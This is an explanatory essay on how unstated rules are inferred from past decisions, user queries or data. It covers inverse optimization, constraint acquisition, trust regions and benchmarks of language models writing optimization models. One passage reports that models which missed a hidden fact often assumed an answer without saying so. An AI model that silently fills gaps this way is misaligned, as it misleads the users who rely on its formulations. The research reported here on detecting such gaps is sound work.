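Inverse optimization starts with decisions that people have made and looks for an objective and constraints that would make those decisions the best available. Because it uses records of those decisions instead of meetings with the people who made them, it can find rules that people follow without thinking about them.

Several rules may fit the same records, however. Suppose the clinic has had 60 staff hours every week and has always done 20 operations and 20 checks. Even if the analyst knows the fees, at least three different rules would explain this:

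| Possible rule | Best plan with 60 hours | Best plan with 90 hours |
|---|---|---|
| At least one check for each operation | 20 operations, 20 checks | 30 operations, 30 checks |
| At least 20 checks a week | 20 operations, 20 checks | 35 operations, 20 checks |
| At most 20 operations a week | 20 operations, 20 checks | 20 operations, 50 checks |

Variety in the records matters more than their number, because a single 90-hour week could settle the question when five hundred identical weeks would not.

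Some rules leave no trace in the records. Suppose the clinic's examination room can hold only 40 checks a week, but the clinic has never come near that limit. Its records would look the same without it. If the clinic grows to 150 hours, a program that has correctly learned to schedule a check for each operation will schedule 50 operations and 50 checks, and ten patients will have no room for their checks.

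It is harder still when the analyst doesn't know the objective either. Suppose an expert chooses repeatedly between options A and B, and A is worth r more than B. A common model of such behaviour is:

chance of choosing A = eʳ ÷ (1 + eʳ)

An observer who sees the expert choose A 88% of the time can work out that r is about 2. But if a safety rule limits A to 60% of choices, every value of r above 0.41 produces the same 60%, so the observer cannot tell a slight preference from a strong one. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this result. In the setting it studies, an observer can normally recover the expert's rewards, apart from differences that do not affect behaviour, but cannot do so when an inequality constraint changes the expert's behaviour.

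Inverse constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to long sequences of actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as using experts' demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints the experts follow. Many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same demonstrations, so these methods generally assume the rewards are known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour, according to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

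Suppose the shortest route to a depot runs through a park, but every lorry driver goes round the park. A program built on the assumption that drivers want short routes will infer that the park road is forbidden. If the real rule is that lorries must avoid all parks, the program won't infer that the other parks are forbidden too, because no driver ever had a reason to cross them. If the company then opens a depot behind one of those parks, the program will send lorries through the park.

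A rule shows up in the records only where breaking it would have brought some advantage. A powerful search makes this limitation worse because it finds advantages that the people in the records never noticed and so never had to refuse.

### Yes-or-no questions

A program can also ask about plans that nobody has tried. In constraint acquisition, a user answers yes-or-no questions about examples, and the program works out the rules. Suppose it is learning how to draw up nurses' shifts:

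1. The user lists the variables, such as the shift that each nurse works on each day, and their possible values.
2. The program builds a list of candidate rules from a fixed set of relations, such as "these two shifts must differ".
3. It shows the user a roster that breaks at least one candidate rule but none of the rules it has already learned, and asks whether the roster is acceptable.
4. If the answer is yes, it deletes every candidate that the roster breaks. If the answer is no, it asks about parts of the roster until it finds the rule responsible.
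5. It stops when every set of candidate rules that fits the answers would allow the same rosters.

With 50 variables and six possible relations between each pair, the list of candidate rules has 7,350 entries. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) explains that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of variables if the program may ask only about complete plans. The paper's method also asks about parts of plans. Given a rejected plan, it can find a broken rule using a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of the plan's size, so doubling the roster adds just a few questions per rule.

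The user doesn't have to put the rules into words but has to answer many questions. If each rule took 20 questions, a roster with 100 rules would take 2,000, and a tired user might answer some of them wrong.

The method also assumes that the candidate list can express the user's rules, as *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) states. Suppose the hospital forbids three night shifts in a row, but the list contains only rules about pairs of shifts. The user accepts any two nights together and rejects all three, and no set of pair rules fits those answers. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) calls this a collapse. A collapse at least shows the user that the list is inadequate. But if the program never shows the user three nights in a row, it can finish normally without learning the rule.

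Constraint acquisition suits rosters and timetables, which have a fixed set of variables. It is much harder to apply to a reward model that scores free text, because nobody can list all the relations that might matter in an essay, and the user often cannot judge part of an argument without seeing the rest.

### Constraints fitted to data

Sometimes people know that a limit exists but cannot write it as a formula. For example, Dantzig could have trained a model on people's ratings and required a predicted rating of at least 6 out of 10 to keep out menus that nobody would eat.

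Maragno and Wiberg (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, set out how to put such a model inside an optimization problem. They cover linear models, decision trees, groups of models and simple neural networks. A decision tree, for example, sorts menus into groups by questions such as whether they contain more than 5 g of salt, and predicts one rating for each group. The modeller gives each group a variable z that must be 0 or 1 and adds:

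sum of all the z's = 1

predicted rating = sum, over all groups, of (group's rating × z)

Further constraints allow a group's z to be 1 only if the menu meets that group's conditions. The solver can then handle the learned rule along with the handwritten ones.

Searching under a learned constraint can favour options that the constraint wrongly accepts. Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve, and some very cheap menus fall short of the required rating by three times the typical error. The model will wrongly accept each of these menus about 0.135% of the time. If there are 1,000 of them with independent errors, the model has a 74% chance of accepting at least one, and that menu will cost less than every good menu. The robot with the faulty simulator failed in the same way.

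One remedy, which Maragno and Wiberg also propose, is to train several models on different samples of the data and require a plan to satisfy them. This removes errors that only one model makes, but it helps much less with errors that all the models share, such as those about menus unlike any that people have rated.

The main remedy for unfamiliar plans is a trust region, which limits the search to plans similar to those in the data. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, argue that without one, nobody can trust a model's predictions about the solutions that an optimizer chooses. Maragno and Wiberg use the convex hull of the data, which contains every weighted average of past plans:

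new plan = λ₁ × plan 1 + λ₂ × plan 2 + …, where no λ is below zero and the λ's add up to 1

Keeping plans within this region can also enforce rules that nobody has stated. If every past plan satisfied a linear constraint, every weighted average of those plans satisfies it too. Suppose the clinic's records contain weeks with 20 operations and 20 checks, 18 and 24, and 15 and 30. Each week has at least as many checks as operations, so every plan in the hull does as well. Maximizing revenue within the hull gives 20 operations and 20 checks, which satisfies this rule even though the modeller didn't know about it.

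This protection is incomplete. A weighted average of past plans can break a rule that isn't linear, such as one that a ward must be either fully staffed or closed. The hull can also contain large gaps between groups of past plans, where the model has no data. Shi and colleagues tried several kinds of trust region and found that isolation forests gave the best solutions in the least time. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a plan as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest.

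A trust region may also contain no plan that satisfies the learned constraint. In that case, *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) keeps the search inside the region but allows plans to violate the constraint at a penalty. This is sensible when the learned constraint is only a rough estimate, but it could be dangerous if the constraint is a safety limit.

Other methods test the real system during the search and correct the learned constraint as they go. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) notes that these methods typically assume noise-free data and direct access to the true function. Both assumptions may hold for a chemist with a reliable test, but neither holds for a clinic that wants to know how many operations exhaust its staff. A survey by Fajemisin and colleagues covers the wider field.

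### Language models that write the optimization model

Many people now describe a problem in ordinary language and let a language model write the objective, constraints and code. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), the most common mistakes in these formulations are missing or incorrect constraints, especially constraints that depend on unstated knowledge of the field.

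*Opt-Verifier* (2026) attributes 37.3% of errors on one set of test problems and 20.0% on another to missing constraints. In *FrontierOR* (2026), which tests models on large problems, 39.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were in specifying constraints. Programming errors were the largest group for Gemini 3.1 Pro (34.6%) and Claude Fable 5 (32.0%). These are shares of all errors, so a model with a high share may still make few errors.

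A missing constraint is harder to notice than a programming error because the program usually still runs. *MM-OptBench* (2026) lists examples such as network plans that ignore capacity and schedules that give one machine two jobs at once. Even a correct answer is weak evidence that the optimization model is right. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Refai and Ahmed (2025) describe an aircraft assignment problem in which a language model included only two of the four true constraints and still got exactly the best value. The missing constraints, including the one on capacity, happened not to change the best value for that data, but they might for other data.

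*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 31 tasks from paid industrial projects. Each model got the client's original materials and could question a simulated client. A hidden program then checked every plan against the client's requirements. The pass rate ranged from 45% for Hy3 to 88% for Grok 4.6. The plans that passed averaged between 97% and 101% of the quality of human experts' plans. The models were therefore much better at optimizing than at meeting every requirement.

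The models could ask questions at any stage, but they asked between 87% and 98% of them before writing any solver code. Later questions more often led to a confirmed solution to a specific problem. About 71% of the questions one model asked while checking a complete plan did so, but no model exceeded 37% for its early questions. A draft plan may help a language model see what to ask, much as a timetable with no checks prompts a nurse to object. But the late questions were few and often arose from a problem the model had already noticed, so asking the early ones later might not make them more useful.

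In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking questions uncovers missing rules. They took 100 complete problems and hid 178 facts, such as whether a courier must return to the starting point. The language model could question a simulated user who knew the hidden facts but revealed only what the model asked about. The best off-the-shelf model, Opus 4.8, found all the important hidden facts in 58% of cases. When models missed a fact, they often assumed an answer without saying so.

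Asking more questions helps, but each further fact takes more questions to find. Ge and colleagues built a system that keeps a list of possible gaps and bases its questions on them. With multiple-choice questions, the system increased the share of cases where DeepSeek V4 Pro found every important fact from 51% to 68%, but it also increased the average number of questions from 2.4 to 10.0. Across all the runs, that is about 25 extra questions for each additional fact. When users answered in their own words, the same system stopped too early in 41% of runs.

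Missing numbers are easier to find than missing rules. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) hid important numbers in 1,723 problems. Its system asks about any number in the program that does not appear in the user's description. On a set of moderately complex linear programs, this raised the share of correct final values from 16.3% to 87.6%, with an average of 1.4 questions. On the most complex set, the share rose from 5.7% to 27.0%. A missing rule may leave nothing in the code to check, but a language model has to fill in a missing number, and the system can then check that number against the description.

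Sadeghi and colleagues also tried using sensitivity analysis to order the questions, asking first about the numbers that most affected the solver's answer. Average accuracy across the seven sets was 66.4% with this ranking and 66.1% without it. The test should have favoured the ranking, because they had used a similar measure of influence to choose which numbers to hide. Using a weaker language model had a much larger effect, cutting accuracy on the moderately complex linear programs from 87.6% to 44.4%, because better numbers could not correct an optimization model with the wrong structure.

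In all three tests, the simulated person already knew the answer to a good question. That is a fair test for the clinic's follow-up checks, which every nurse knows about. But the tests don't cover rules nobody has thought of yet, and the simulated answers are probably more accurate than a busy client's would be.

### What happens as problems grow

Finding a rule is worth the work when many later decisions use it. Suppose each rule takes two hours to find, discuss and write down. A school district with 100 rules would spend 200 hours, which is little for a timetable that saves millions of dollars and may last for years. But if a general-purpose assistant handles 10,000 kinds of task, each with five separate unwritten rules, finding them all would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. Broad rules that cover many tasks would reduce this time, and language models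 can already draft the questions, but the work still requires people who know the answers.

More people can do more work, but they won't find a fault that none of them can recognize. If each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing a fault, five reviewers will catch it 83% of the time. If the fault is in a protein that nobody can assess by looking at its sequence, a thousand reviewers will miss it. Generating alternatives doesn't help, because people still have to judge each one. Where a laboratory test exists, it can replace human judgement.

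The number of possible outputs matters less once somebody has written an exact rule. A computer can search a million timetables for missing follow-up checks almost as easily as one. But rules about free text, such as a ban on misleading the reader, usually need a learned judge to apply them, and the more answers the search tries, the more likely it is to find one that the judge wrongly accepts.

Trust regions avoid most of this work because they require only records of acceptable plans, but they also exclude the new plans that are the reason to use a powerful search. A clinic could widen the region in small steps and show its staff the first timetable that falls outside the old region. Staff are most likely to notice a fault in a timetable that differs only slightly from ones they have worked with.
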